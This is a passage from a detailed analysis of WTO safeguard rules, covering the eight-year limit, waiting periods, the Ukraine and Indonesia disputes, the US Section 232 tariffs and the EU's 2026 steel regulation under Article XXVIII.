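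These figures make it more plausible that trade barriers and excess capacity led exporters to send steel to Europe. They do not fully resolve Turkey's objections that overcapacity and European imports had not risen at the same time, and that European imports had increased before the American steel tariff.

Some companies and governments argued that the Commission should end the measure because no new explanation could repair it. They also pointed to later events, including changes to the American tariff, the energy crisis and how European steelmakers had performed under the safeguard. The Commission refused to consider any of this. It said its task was to supplement the findings of early 2019 with information already available then, and that the purpose of complying was to let an authority supply better reasoning.

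That position has some logic, because if an authority's mistake was a bad explanation, a good explanation corrects it, and a decision made in 2019 should be judged on what was known in 2019. But the measure was in its fifth year when the annex appeared, and the new text gave exporters no information about whether Europe still needed protection in 2023. Only the extension test addresses that question, and the Commission had applied it to its own measure in 2021.

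### Old data and a missing timetable in Ukraine

Ukraine lost an earlier case partly because its evidence was out of date. It joined the WTO in May 2008 and cut its car tariff from 25 to 10 per cent. The financial crisis followed within months. Car sales fell from 623,000 in 2008 to about 162,000 in 2009, and the share of buyers using credit fell from about half to about 5 per cent.

Ukraine opened a safeguard investigation in the middle of 2011, using data from 2008 to 2010. Over those two years, imports of the cars in question fell by 71 per cent but rose by 37.9 per cent relative to domestic production, because Ukrainian factories cut their output even more. A relative increase can meet the requirement that imports have risen, so the absolute fall did not in itself rule out a safeguard.

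The authority reached its conclusions in April 2012 but did not publish them until 14 March 2013, and the duties took effect a month later. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Lester think competing lobbies may explain the delay, since domestic carmakers wanted the duties and importers opposed them. In June 2012 the economy minister, Petro Poroshenko, announced that the investigation had found good reasons to protect the market, although nobody outside the government could read the findings. Media reports linked him to the ownership of Bogdan, one of the carmakers supporting the request. People around a national authority may have a personal interest in a case as well as a national one.

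The newest figures in the investigation were more than two years old by the time of publication. A government may apply a safeguard when a product "is being imported" in increased quantities, and the panel read the present tense literally. Makhinova, Brovko and Mykuliak (2016) explain in *Ukraine* that the increase has to be recent both when the investigation begins and when the measure applies. Ukraine had also compared only the first and last years of its data, without explaining what happened in between. The carmakers' condition had worsened while imports were falling relative to production, and had begun to improve when relative imports rose. One would expect the opposite if imports were causing the harm.

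The ruling concerned the first imposition of a measure, but it probably matters for extensions too. Article 7.2 requires the authority to follow the procedures of Articles 2 to 5 when it decides whether protection is still necessary, and the panel based the requirement of recent data on Article 2. An authority that relied on the original import figures to extend a measure in its fourth year would be open to the same criticism.

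Ukraine's safeguard duties on imported cars started at 6.46 per cent for those with smaller engines and 12.95 per cent for those with larger ones. Ukraine planned to cut them by a third of the starting rate after 12 months and again after 24. It made both cuts, and the rates stood at 2.15 and 4.32 per cent when the panel ruled in June 2015, according to Mondaq's *Safeguard duties on imports of passenger cars to Ukraine will be revoked* (2015). These cuts were far steeper than those in the American solar extension. The panel concluded that Japan, which had brought the case, had not shown that Ukraine breached its obligation to loosen the measure progressively.

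Japan had more success with its claims about what Ukraine disclosed and when. Ukraine consulted Japan on 19 April 2012, before it decided on the measure. The USTR observed in a submission to the panel that Ukraine seemed to have given Japan no timetable for the loosening before the consultations. The public notice of March 2013 did not contain one either. The panel held that this omission did not breach the rules on published reports, but that Ukraine had denied Japan an adequate opportunity to discuss the measure by not providing the timetable in time for the consultations.

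That failure led to a second breach. Article 8.1 requires a government imposing a safeguard to try to maintain the overall balance of trade benefits between itself and the exporting countries, for instance through compensation. The WTO panel reasoned that without a timetable, Japan could not know what an equivalent offer would look like. If imports stayed constant, for example, a duty of 12.95 per cent for three years would cost exporters and their customers half as much again as one that fell each year, from 12.95 to 8.63 to 4.32 per cent, so fair compensation for the falling duty would be too small for the constant one.

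Together with the steel ruling, this makes the timetable more important before a measure starts than afterwards. A government has to show exporting countries the timetable early enough for them to bargain over it. Once the measure is running, the government can apparently slow the loosening without breaching Article 7.4, even if those countries bargained on the basis of the faster schedule. An exporting country that accepts compensation would be wise to ask for a clause covering such a slowdown.

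The panel suggested that Ukraine revoke the duties because of the nature and number of the breaches. Ukraine did so on 30 September 2015, about six and a half months before they were due to end.

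## The eight-year limit and the waiting period that follows

A safeguard must end after eight years, even if the government can show that its industry still needs protection and is still adjusting. Article 7.3 of the Agreement on Safeguards sets this limit, and the only exception is two extra years for developing countries. Exporters can work out from the calendar when a measure must end, whereas any extension before then depends on an investigating authority's judgment.

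Without a waiting period, a government could evade the eight-year limit by ending one safeguard and starting another on the same product days later. Article 7.5 therefore requires a wait as long as the first measure was in force, with a minimum of two years.

### Counting the waiting period

The European Union applied its steel safeguard from 19 July 2018 to 30 June 2026, 18 days short of eight years. It therefore cannot apply a new safeguard to the same steel until mid-June 2034. The WTO agreement bars only applying a measure during the waiting period, so the European Commission could open an investigation in 2033 and have a new safeguard ready for the day the period ends.

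The waiting period applies only to products the safeguard covered, so the industry's other products stay eligible for new measures. The Commission could impose provisional measures on grain-oriented electrical steel in September 2026, less than three months after the steel safeguard ended, because the safeguard had never covered it. Four other categories of steel are a harder case, because they joined the safeguard only in February 2019, when the definitive measure began. Article 7.5 could mean that the waiting period runs separately for each product, which would end it for these four in late November 2033, or that it runs for the measure as a whole, which would make them wait until June 2034 like the rest.

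Together, the two rules limit how much of the time a product can be under safeguards. A government that always uses the full eight years and reimposes safeguards as soon as the rules allow can protect a product half the time.

| Length of each measure | Shortest wait before the next | Largest share of time protected |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years | Eight years | 50% |
| Two years | Two years | 50% |
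| One year | Two years | 33% |
| 180 days, using the exception for short measures | Up to three measures in five years | About 30% |
| Ten years, in a developing country | Five years | 67% |
| Four years, in a developing country | Two years | 67% |

In principle, the waiting period gives a government a reason to end a safeguard early. If it ends the safeguard after four years, it can impose another on the same product from the ninth year, but if it extends the safeguard to eight, it must wait until the seventeenth. This is probably a weak deterrent, because the ministers who decide on the extension get the extra protection at once, while their successors are the ones who can't use a safeguard.

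Article 7.6 relaxes the wait for measures of 180 days or less, which would suit seasonal goods such as strawberries. If a country protects its strawberry growers from 1 March to 27 August 2027, it can do so again from March 2028 and from March 2029. In March 2030, however, there would be three measures in the preceding five years, one more than the exception allows, so the growers would have to wait until at least March 2032.

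The wording might even allow a short measure to follow a long one. A year must have passed since the government introduced "a safeguard measure" on the product, and by the summer of 2026 almost eight years had passed since the EU introduced its steel safeguard. But the article allows a short measure to be applied "again", which suggests that the earlier one must have been short too. In any case, 180 days of relief would have been of little use to European steelmakers.

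Some developing countries have written the longer maximum in Article 9.2 into their own laws. But no member had ever notified the WTO of a safeguard that used the extra time, according to *Article 9, Developing Country Members* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press commentary on the agreement. Few safeguards could have used it since, because only those that began in 2018 or earlier could have entered their ninth year by now. The shorter wait, half the length of the measure, is probably the more useful concession, since it helps any developing country whose measure lasted more than two years.

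### The safeguards that ended in 2026

The American solar tariff ended in February 2026, and the United States may not apply another safeguard to the same cells and panels until February 2034. Many suppliers already faced other duties much higher than the safeguard's final 14 per cent. The United States has charged anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on Chinese solar cells since 2012, and on cells and panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam since June 2025. The United States was also investigating imports from India, Indonesia and Laos when the safeguard ended. The eight-year limit does not apply to these duties. The end of the safeguard therefore mattered most to exporters in countries that the other duties did not cover.

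The European and British steel safeguards both ended on 30 June 2026. The United Kingdom copied much of the EU's measure into its own system after Brexit. It counted the time limit from 2018, though it could have argued that a British safeguard began only when the country started running its own trade policy in 2021, which would have given it until 2028.

Neither government was willing to let protection lapse. The EU had anti-dumping or anti-subsidy duties on several kinds of steel, but it had decided more than a year in advance that it wanted protection for the whole sector. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2025) repeats the Commission's conclusion of March 2025 that global overcapacity in steel could not reasonably be expected to disappear before the safeguard expired. The Commission thought the effects of overcapacity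 would probably get worse as other countries closed their markets. Its *Protecting EU steelmaking* puts that overcapacity at more than 620 million tonnes and forecasts a rise to 721 million, over five times what the EU uses in a year.

If the Commission was right, a safeguard had been the wrong instrument for some time. The eight-year limit makes sense when a surge is temporary or the industry can adapt to it. European steelmakers could replace every furnace and still face global steel capacity far above demand. A critic might answer that an industry that still needs protection after eight years should shrink, and that the limit exists to force this outcome. Under the agreement, a developed country cannot argue for a longer period, because nobody has the power to grant one.

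### What replaced the steel safeguards

Regulation (EU) 2026/1384 began to apply on 1 July 2026, the day after the safeguard ended. It lets in 18,345,922 tonnes of steel a year without the extra duty, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation. The European Commission's *New EU safeguards on steel imports from third countries* puts the reduction from the 2024 quotas at about 47 per cent, which implies that they totalled roughly 34.6 million tonnes. (The title uses the word "safeguards", although the EU is not allowed to apply a safeguard to this steel until 2034.) The duty on steel beyond the quota doubled from 25 to 50 per cent, so an importer now pays €300 instead of €150 on a €600 tonne of steel brought in after the quota has run out.

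The new system looks much like the old one. It covers 30 categories of steel, two more than before by the Commission's count, and sets a separate quota for each. Customs authorities manage the quotas quarter by quarter. Imports from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are exempt, as they were under the safeguard. Under a new rule, importers have had to prove since October 2026 in which country the steel was first melted and cast, so that the Commission can trace, for example, Chinese steel that another country has rolled into sheets.

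The largest change is that the regulation has no fixed expiry date, as CMS's *Unprecedented EU Steel Regulation targets global overcapacity*, a law firm's summary, notes. Agence Europe's *Steel safeguard measures* reported in April that the aim was to limit imports "on a permanent basis". The Commission must report on how the regulation is working by 30 June 2028 and every two years after that. By 30 June 2029, and every three years after that, it must evaluate whether the regulation is effective, including whether the circumstances that justified it persist. If they do not, the Commission may, but need not, propose an amendment. The quotas and the duty stay in place until the European Parliament and the Council pass another law.

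The new regulation does not require the restriction to be loosened either. The Commission can set the total quota anywhere between 14.4 and 22.2 million tonnes, which means cutting the current amount by up to 21.5 per cent or raising it by up to 21 per cent. That power lasts for five years from 25 June 2026 and renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Protection under the safeguard ended unless the Commission could justify continuing it, but it now continues unless legislators agree to stop it, so exporters have no end date to plan for.

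The British replacement also began on 1 July. A briefing by the law firm Blomstein, published by Chambers, describes substantially smaller quotas, some reserved for particular countries, and a 50 per cent tariff on imports above them. The United Kingdom introduced this as a customs measure within a wider steel strategy, and said it was needed for national security and secure supplies. Blomstein's lawyers think the main purpose was to stop steel shut out of the EU from being sent to Britain instead. The EU gave the same reason in 2018, when the United States had just closed its market. Each country's barrier gives its neighbours a reason to build their own, even after a safeguard has reached its eight-year limit.

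### Renegotiating a tariff under Article XXVIII

The EU had promised other WTO members a tariff of zero on steel. While the safeguard lasted, the EU relied on Article XIX of the GATT to charge 25 per cent on imports above the quota. Without a safeguard, a 50 per cent duty breaks the promise unless the EU changes it through the procedure in Article XXVIII. The United States used the same procedure for felt hats in 1956.

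A member can normally change its bound tariffs on the first day of each three-year period, counted from 1 January 1958. The next such day is 1 January 2027. The member has to announce its intention three to six months beforehand. At other times it needs permission from the WTO's General Council, where any member can block a decision. Under Article XXVIII:5, a member can also reserve the right, before a three-year period begins, to renegotiate at any time during it.

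The member must negotiate with the countries to which it originally made the promise and with the principal suppliers of the product, and must consult other countries with a substantial interest in the trade. The negotiators are supposed to keep the overall level of market access about as favourable as before. In the classic bargain, a country that raises its tariff on steel lowers its tariffs on something else that the steel-exporting countries sell.

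The WTO's *Understanding on the Interpretation of Article XXVIII* contains a formula for cases like this one, in which a quota replaces unlimited access. Compensation should exceed the trade actually affected, because suppliers also lose the chance to grow. Suppose a country sold 1 million tonnes of steel in each of the last three years and now receives a quota of 600,000. The formula adds at least 10 per cent to its past sales, so its future trade counts as 1.1 million tonnes. The country can then ask for compensation on 500,000 tonnes, even though its present sales fall by at most 400,000.

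The choice of years is important for European steel because the safeguard's quotas had held down imports since 2018. Any calculation from recent sales therefore understates what suppliers would have sold in an open market. The formula requires a "representative" period, and exporters can reasonably argue that no year under the safeguard was representative.

If the talks fail, the importing country may raise its tariff anyway. The suppliers may then withdraw concessions of equivalent value by raising their own tariffs on a similar amount of trade. They must give 30 days' notice and act within six months of the increase. They may withdraw only concessions that they originally negotiated with the country that raised its tariff. The higher tariffs must apply to imports from every WTO member, so South Korea, for example, could not raise tariffs on European goods alone.

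Unlike a safeguard, a tariff increase under Article XXVIII requires no showing of injury, adjustment or a surge in imports, and it can be permanent. However, the importing country is supposed to compensate its suppliers from the start, whereas they cannot retaliate for the first three years against a lawful safeguard that follows an absolute increase in imports. When the eight years end, the country can therefore either stop protecting the industry or continue under Article XXVIII and owe compensation. Whether the limit has any force depends on whether suppliers can actually obtain that compensation.

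### Crochet and Zhou's objections

The Commission proposed the new regulation on 7 October 2025, and criticism followed within weeks. In the guest post *Too Big To Fail*, Crochet and Zhou, a trade lawyer and a law professor, called it essentially a continuation of the safeguard with smaller quotas and a higher duty. They thought it might break both the waiting period in Article 7.5 and the EU's zero-tariff commitment. The Commission defended the regulation under Article XXVIII, so most of their objections concerned how the EU was using that article.

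They began with the timing. The regulation was to start in July 2026, six months before the next regular date for changing tariffs, and they thought the General Council was unlikely to agree unanimously to an earlier date. The EU would therefore raise its duty before completing the procedure that made the higher duty legal.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because Crochet and Zhou did not discuss reserving the right to renegotiate in advance. A member that had reserved this right for 2024 to 2026 could renegotiate during that period without asking the General Council. Suppliers' six months to respond under WTO rules originally ended on 1 January 2027, which suggests that the EU regards its tariff change as having taken effect on 1 July 2026. That is consistent with a reservation, although the Commission's public account of its legal case does not explain the dates.

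The size of the change troubled them too. In 2011 Ukraine asked to renegotiate 371 tariff lines, the individual product entries in a country's tariff schedule. Most members, including the EU and South Korea, answered that Article XXVIII was not meant for such broad changes and that Ukraine could never offer enough compensation. Ukraine withdrew its request. Kanth (2026) reported in *China to highlight proper use of tariff schedule modifications at WTO* that the European and British steel proposals opened up nearly 400 tariff lines. The EU might argue that its case differs because all its lines concern one sector, while Ukraine's request covered farm and industrial goods and came soon after Ukraine had joined the WTO. Still, Article XXVIII does not limit the number of products, and the EU now relies on a reading that it opposed when Ukraine made its request.

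Another objection was that the EU would divide the quotas unfairly. Article XIII of the GATT requires a country that divides a quota among suppliers to aim for the shares they would have had without the restriction. The proposal allowed the Commission to consider other factors, such as whether a supplier had a free trade agreement with the EU, had reached a deal in the Article XXVIII talks or was helping to fight overcapacity. Crochet and Zhou saw this as an attempt to build a "steel club".

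The final distribution gives them some support. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on Implementing the EU's Steel Regulation*, officials reserved half of the total for countries with free trade agreements and opened the other half to everyone, including those countries. Most of the reserved half goes to countries that each supplied at least 5 per cent of imports between 2022 and 2024, in proportion to their past sales. A country without a trade agreement gets none of that half, however much it sold in the past. The EU could reply that the GATT allows free-trade partners better treatment, but the new quotas create a tariff advantage in steel rather than preserve one, because the EU's steel tariff used to be zero for everyone.

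The free trade agreements are a separate problem because they guarantee tariff-free steel, and changing the EU's commitments at the WTO does not change its commitments to Japan or South Korea. Crochet and Zhou noted that many of the agreements have safeguard clauses, but that these often cap the duty at the rate the EU charged when the agreement began, which for steel was zero. The regulation lets the Commission use these bilateral safeguards if they comply with the agreement in question, but does not explain how a 50 per cent duty could comply with a cap of zero.

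### The Commission's case

The Commission's central point is that members have a right under WTO law to change a tariff promise. A member that follows the procedure, negotiates and accepts the consequences has kept to the rules, even if its partners dislike the result. In its October 2025 recommendation, the Commission acknowledged that the EU might have to lower tariffs on other products as compensation, and that countries which did not agree might raise their own tariffs. In a text dated 2 December, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2025) named the Commission as negotiator.

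By the summer of 2026, the Commission had negotiated with more than twenty partners, most of which had free trade agreements with the EU, and a "significant number" had provisionally accepted their quotas. Their acceptance may answer the objection about free trade agreements better than any legal argument could, because a government that has accepted its quota has little reason to sue over it, but it does not help exporters outside those agreements.

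Suppliers as a group have lost nearly half of their previous steel quotas, and the compensation on offer seems to consist mainly of shares in what remains. In its account of the talks, the Commission emphasises the share each partner can keep and mentions no specific tariff cut on other goods. A supplier with a good quota may well prefer this to a lower tariff on something its steelmakers do not produce. But the total is fixed at 18.3 million tonnes unless the Commission uses its power to change it, so a larger share for one country normally means a smaller one for another.

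### Where the talks stand

Kanth reported that several governments objected when the Council for Trade in Goods met in November 2025. Turkey criticised the smaller quotas and the doubled duty, and India, South Korea and Taiwan also raised concerns. Japan complained that earlier European limits on how much any one country could ship under certain shared quotas had already cut its sales drastically. In March 2026 the United Kingdom asked to raise its own bound tariffs on steel from zero to 50 per cent. A negotiator who asked not to be quoted told Kanth that the expiry of the safeguards had triggered both the European and the British requests.

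A year later the EU still had not finished. At the Council's meeting in November 2026, members approved its request to give suppliers six more months, until 1 July 2027, to withdraw concessions, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). Most of the four members who commented welcomed the extra time. China proposed technical discussions on how governments had used Article XXVIII, and said it was not seeking new rules. Some members were open to the idea, while others thought existing guidance already answered most of China's questions.

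Exporters are bargaining over a restriction already in force. Some quotas for the last quarter of 2026 had run out by mid-November, including those for China and for countries with free trade agreements (Haas (2026), in *EU steel import quotas under FTA-CSQ and FTA-Others exhausted for several products*). Japan and South Korea have asked for larger quotas for flat steel, and European steelmakers plan to oppose them (Silva (2026), in *Asian, North African exporters seek EU TRQ adjustments*). At a summit on 20 November, the EU and the United Kingdom, which each now charge a 50 per cent duty, agreed to limit the damage to each other's supply chains and to review progress on steel every four months (Silva (2026), in *EU and UK agree to strengthen steel trade cooperation*).

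The legal uncertainty gives exporters some leverage. Blomstein's lawyers point out that a WTO panel could treat the new quotas as a continuation of the old safeguard, which the waiting period would forbid. But timing now favours the EU. Unless members extend the deadline again, a supplier that has neither reached an agreement nor withdrawn concessions by 1 July 2027 loses its right to withdraw them under Article XXVIII. The 50 per cent duty stays in place either way.

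## Which import restrictions the limits cover

The eight-year limit, the duty to loosen restrictions over time and the waiting period apply only to safeguard measures. A government that raises a tariff on another legal basis can keep it for as long as that basis allows. Article 1 of the Agreement on Safeguards defines safeguards as measures "provided for in Article XIX" of the GATT. The agreement's preamble aims to eliminate "measures that escape such control", meaning multilateral control over safeguards, but Article 11 exempts many measures from the agreement.

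### An Indonesian duty that everyone called a safeguard

In July 2014, after an investigation under its safeguard law, Indonesia put a duty on imports of galvalume, thin sheet steel coated with an aluminium-zinc alloy. It notified the Committee on Safeguards and exempted 120 countries, citing the exception for developing countries that supply little. Taiwan and Vietnam complained at the WTO that Indonesia had not shown a recent rise in imports, a threat of serious injury or a causal link between them. All three governments assumed that the duty was a safeguard.

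At its first meeting, the panel asked Indonesia which GATT obligation the duty suspended. Indonesia answered that it had a bound tariff of 40 per cent on galvalume, but later corrected itself and said it had none. It could therefore have charged any duty without an investigation. In August 2017 the panel held that the duty was not a safeguard and dismissed every claim that depended on its being one.

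All three governments appealed. The Appellate Body's report, the WTO's *Indonesia* (2018), upheld the result and set out a two-part test. A safeguard must suspend a GATT obligation, or withdraw or modify a concession such as a bound tariff. That step must also be designed to prevent or remedy serious injury to a domestic industry from increased imports.

No part of the Indonesian measure met both requirements. The duty may well have been designed to protect steelmakers, but it suspended no WTO obligation. The exemption for 120 countries arguably suspended one, the most-favoured-nation rule that a member must treat all other members alike. But the exemption let more steel in, so Indonesia could hardly have designed it to protect anyone from imports. *Indonesia* (Prusa and Vermulst, 2020), a commentary on the case, suggests in its subtitle that the measure looked like a safeguard but was not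 one.

Prusa and Vermulst think Indonesia likely called the duty a safeguard partly because Vietnam, the largest supplier, belongs to a free trade area with Indonesia and so does not pay the ordinary tariff. But the panel classified the duty as an ordinary one, so Indonesia could not use the safeguard rules to justify exempting 120 countries, and the panel found that the exemption breached the most-favoured-nation rule.

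The Appellate Body also held that a panel must classify a measure for itself, even when the parties agree. The panel should look at the measure's "design, structure, and expected operation". The description in national law, the procedure that led to the measure and any notification to the Committee are evidence, but none is decisive. The Appellate Body rejected the United States' argument that a measure is a safeguard only if the government imposing it says so, as IELP Blog's *Implications of Indonesia—Safeguards for US 232 Challenges* (2018) noted. The title refers to the steel and aluminium tariffs that the United States had introduced five months before the ruling and denied were safeguards.

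The ruling also distinguishes whether a measure is a safeguard from whether it is lawful. Applying a safeguard only for as long as necessary is a requirement for lawfulness, so a restriction with no end date can still be a safeguard, although an unlawful one. Otherwise a government could avoid the eight-year limit by not setting an end date.

### The American steel and aluminium tariffs

Under Article 11.1(c), the agreement does not apply to measures that a member takes "pursuant to provisions of GATT 1994 other than Article XIX", or to measures under the other WTO agreements on goods, such as anti-dumping duties. Without some exclusion of this kind, a country that permanently raises a bound tariff to help an industry, and compensates supplier countries under Article XXVIII, might have to undo the bargain after eight years.

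The words "pursuant to" could mean that the government complied with the other provision, or only that it acted under it. This matters when a government invokes a provision but turns out not to meet its conditions, as happened with the American tariffs of 2018.

Section 232 of the US Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department investigated steel and aluminium under this law. Its steel report cited mill closures, falling employment, reduced profits and the high share of imports in the market, according to Raja (2022), in *Trade*. The department recommended restrictions that would let steelmakers run at about 80 per cent of capacity. An authority investigating serious injury must consider much the same factors, including market share, capacity utilisation, profits and employment. The department also argued that a weakened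 industry might be unable to supply the armed forces and critical infrastructure in an emergency. In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium.

China asked for consultations on 5 April. According to USTR's *Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products*, China's claims included a breach of Article 7, which contains the time limits, and the United States replied that the WTO could not review a matter of national security. If the tariffs had been safeguards, the United States would have had to justify extending them in March 2022 and to end them in March 2026.

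Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought similar complaints. Four panels, all with the same three members, ruled on 9 December 2022. In China's case, the WTO (2022) panel found that the tariffs exceeded the American bound rates and that exemptions for countries such as Australia and South Korea discriminated against other countries. It rejected China's safeguard claims because the United States had acted under Article XXI, the GATT's security exception.

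The panel also rejected the security defence, which covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States had pointed to worldwide excess capacity in steel and aluminium, and to statements by the G7 and the chair of an OECD meeting that called it a serious problem. The panel did not find that this amounted to such an emergency. The tariffs therefore counted as security measures, which put them outside the safeguard rules, but the security exception did not justify them. They were unlawful from the start, and no time limit had ever applied to them.

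The other three panels reached the same conclusions on both points. They also found that American quotas on metal from Argentina, Brazil and South Korea broke the GATT's general ban on quotas. The United States had agreed on alternatives to the tariffs with some of the countries it exempted, and such arrangements look much like the export restraints that the Agreement on Safeguards prohibits. But a measure covered by Article 11.1(c) is exempt from the whole agreement, including that prohibition.

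USTR (2022) responded that the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" a member on its security. The United States announced that it would appeal to the Appellate Body, which no longer had enough members to hear the case. According to the law-firm alert *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, that put the disputes on hold indefinitely and left the tariffs in place.

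### Why Turkey could not retaliate

In 2018, without waiting for a ruling, Turkey imposed extra duties on American goods, including nuts, rice, tobacco, coal and car parts. The duties ranged from 4 to 70 per cent, according to Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global Trade Rules*. Article 8.2 of the Agreement on Safeguards lets exporting countries retaliate against a safeguard in this way under certain conditions. Turkey argued that the American tariffs were "safeguard measures in all but their name". The United States brought a case of its own, and a panel ruled on it on 19 December 2023.

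Turkey read "pursuant to" as requiring compliance. It pointed to the Spanish text's *de conformidad con*, which can mean "in conformity with". Turkey argued that the United States had not justified the tariffs under Article XXI, so Article 11.1(c) could not exclude them, and that their features made them safeguards.

The WTO panel disagreed with Turkey, mainly because of the wording around "pursuant to". Neighbouring paragraphs of Article 11.1 use "conforms with" or "into conformity with" where they require compliance, and the French text of paragraph (c) uses *en vertu de*, meaning "by virtue of". The drafting history also supported the panel's reading. Two drafts from 1990 protected measures taken "in conformity with" or "consistent with" other GATT provisions. By December 1991, the negotiators had replaced those words with "pursuant to" in paragraph (c) but kept references to conformity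 in the others. The panel added that Turkey had confused which rules apply to a measure with whether the measure obeys them.

That left the question of whether the United States had really acted under Article XXI. The panel agreed with Turkey that a government's own label does not settle this. It relied on several features of the tariffs:

- The Commerce Department had to consult the Secretary of Defense.
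- The tariffs covered products with uses in defence and critical infrastructure.
- The president had exempted some countries because of their security relationships with the United States.
- American communications to WTO bodies had consistently referred to Article XXI.

Turkey countered with a memorandum in which the Secretary of Defense had written that the findings did not affect defence programmes' ability to obtain the steel and aluminium they needed. Military requirements were about 3 per cent of American production of each metal. The panel answered that the Secretary had also agreed in the memorandum that unfairly traded imports harmed national security, and that the rest of Turkey's point concerned whether the tariffs met the conditions of Article XXI. The panel had already decided that this question did not affect the classification.

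Because there was no safeguard, Turkey had no right to retaliate under Article 8.2, and its duties had to meet the ordinary rules. They broke those rules because they applied only to American goods and exceeded Turkey's bound tariffs on 201 tariff lines. A WTO panel had read Article 11.1(c) the same way in August 2023, in the parallel case *China* (2023).

Both panels started with Article 11.1(c). Because that provision excluded the tariffs, they did not have to apply the Appellate Body's two-part test from the Indonesian case. The tariffs might well have passed that test, since they exceeded bound rates and were meant to revive an industry facing rising imports.

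### Choosing a legal basis, and with it a time limit

Suppose two countries each put a 25 per cent tariff on tiles after the same surge in imports. The first holds an injury investigation, notifies a safeguard, lowers the tariff on schedule and removes it after eight years. The second says its army needs a domestic supply of tiles for its barracks, cites Article XXI and sets no end date. If a panel followed the 2023 rulings, the Agreement on Safeguards would not limit how long the second country could keep its tariff, and other countries could not retaliate under Article 8.2, even though the second country had the weaker justification.

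IELP Blog's *The thin line between "consistent with" GATT Article XXI and "pursuant to" GATT Article XXI* (2023) raises the main objection to the panels' reading, that the outcome depended heavily on how the United States had described its own measures, at home and at the WTO. In the Indonesian case, the United States had argued unsuccessfully that a measure is a safeguard only if the country imposing it says so. It later got much the same result under Article 11.1(c).

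The reply is that every other legal basis has its own conditions and costs.

| Legal basis | What the government must show | Longest duration | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard (Article XIX) | Increased imports that cause or threaten serious injury | Eight years, or ten for developing countries | Compensation or retaliation, though often not in the first three years |
| Article XXVIII renegotiation | Nothing about injury | None | Compensation, or withdrawal of equivalent concessions by suppliers |
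| Security exception (Article XXI) | One of a few listed circumstances, such as war | None | The measure is unlawful if the defence fails |
| Anti-dumping duty | Sales at unfairly low prices that injure an industry | Five years, renewable after each review | Applies only to the countries and firms found to be dumping |
| Tariff within the bound rate | Nothing | None | Possible only where the bound rate is higher than the tariff now charged |

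As an example of the last row, a country that has bound its tile tariff at 40 per cent and charges 10 can raise it to 40 tomorrow and keep it there. Indonesia had even more freedom on galvalume because it had no bound rate. Raising a tariff in such cases doesn't evade a time limit, because exporters were never promised a lower one. Article XXVIII is also a fair alternative if suppliers get real compensation for permanently losing access.

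The objection applies most strongly to the security exception, because the conditions of Article XXI restrain a government only if someone can enforce them. The country with the barracks would very probably lose its case, as the United States did. But it could keep its tariff during the case, and afterwards too if it could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer sits.

Turkey's reading would have closed this gap, but with a considerable drawback. A country hit by a security tariff would have had to judge for itself whether the defence was valid, and could have retaliated based on that judgment years before any panel ruled. The text and the drafting history also support the panels' reading. The problem seems to come more from what the negotiators agreed in 1991 than from how the panels read it.

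Even so, a government's choice is not completely free. The United States could show from the record that it had cited security since the first day of its investigation. A government that investigated injury under its safeguard law, and mentioned security only when the eight years ran out, would find it much harder to persuade a panel that it had acted under Article XXI.

### The steel rules of July 2026

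The European Union and the United Kingdom replaced their steel safeguards the day after they expired, with smaller quotas and a 50 per cent duty. Both defended the new measures at the Committee on Safeguards meeting on 26 October 2026. According to a WTO note on the meeting, Japan said the EU's change to its tariff commitments appeared intended to maintain restrictions equivalent to the expired safeguard. Japan and Indonesia questioned whether the EU's approach was consistent with the Agreement on Safeguards. China and Australia objected to how restrictive it was, and Japan and South Korea raised concerns about the British measure. The EU and the United Kingdom each replied that their measure was not a safeguard.

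Four days after the meeting, the EU opened a safeguard investigation into hybrid cars and notified the Committee the same day, according to the WTO's *EU launches safeguard investigation on certain new hybrid vehicles* (2026). It has not followed this procedure for the new steel regulation, which it adopted under its general powers over trade policy. Under the Appellate Body's test, these facts support the EU's position but do not prove it.

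A panel that followed the 2023 rulings would first ask which provision the EU had acted under. The EU has a strong case that it acted under Article XXVIII, because the Council authorised negotiations under that article seven months before the regulation took effect. If the panel agreed, Article 11.1(c) would exclude the regulation from the Safeguards Agreement, even if the EU had raised its duty too early or offered too little compensation. Exporters could still win a case on those points for breach of the EU's tariff promise, but the waiting period would not apply.

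To persuade the panel to rule differently, exporters could argue that the earlier cases concerned the security exception and that panel reports do not bind later panels. The Appellate Body has never reviewed this reading of "pursuant to", because it had stopped hearing appeals before the first of those rulings. Blomstein's lawyers stress in their briefing for Chambers that panels can look past national classifications to a measure's actual legal and economic effects.

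If the panel did apply the two-part test, the first part would be easy to settle, because the EU had promised a tariff of zero and now charges 50 per cent above the quota. The argument would be about the second part, the regulation's purpose. The regulation is meant to protect the EU market from the "negative trade-related effects of global overcapacity", in the words of EUROMETAL's *European Commission seeks feedback on the new EU Steel Regulation* (2026). The EU could argue that overcapacity is a lasting condition of the world market and calls for a lasting change in its tariff, whereas a safeguard responds to a surge in imports.

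Exporters can fairly point out that overcapacity harms European steelmakers mainly because the surplus steel arrives as imports, and that the Commission gave overcapacity as one of its reasons for the safeguard itself. The new system also keeps most of the safeguard's structure. The regulation's lack of an end date would not help the EU's case much, because the Appellate Body treats the duration rules as conditions a safeguard must meet to be lawful.

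The EU's past position would be awkward for it here. In the Indonesian case, it argued that measures must be classified objectively, whatever national law calls them, and that the defining feature of a safeguard is the suspension of an obligation or the change to a concession, rather than conditions such as increased imports and injury. On that definition, the new regulation would be a safeguard unless Article 11.1(c) excluded it.

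The British government has relied on both a tariff renegotiation and national security to justify its measure. Either basis could take the measure outside the Agreement on Safeguards. But renegotiation under Article XXVIII looks safer, because a security defence would have to satisfy the exception that the United States failed to satisfy in 2022, when overcapacity was also part of the background.

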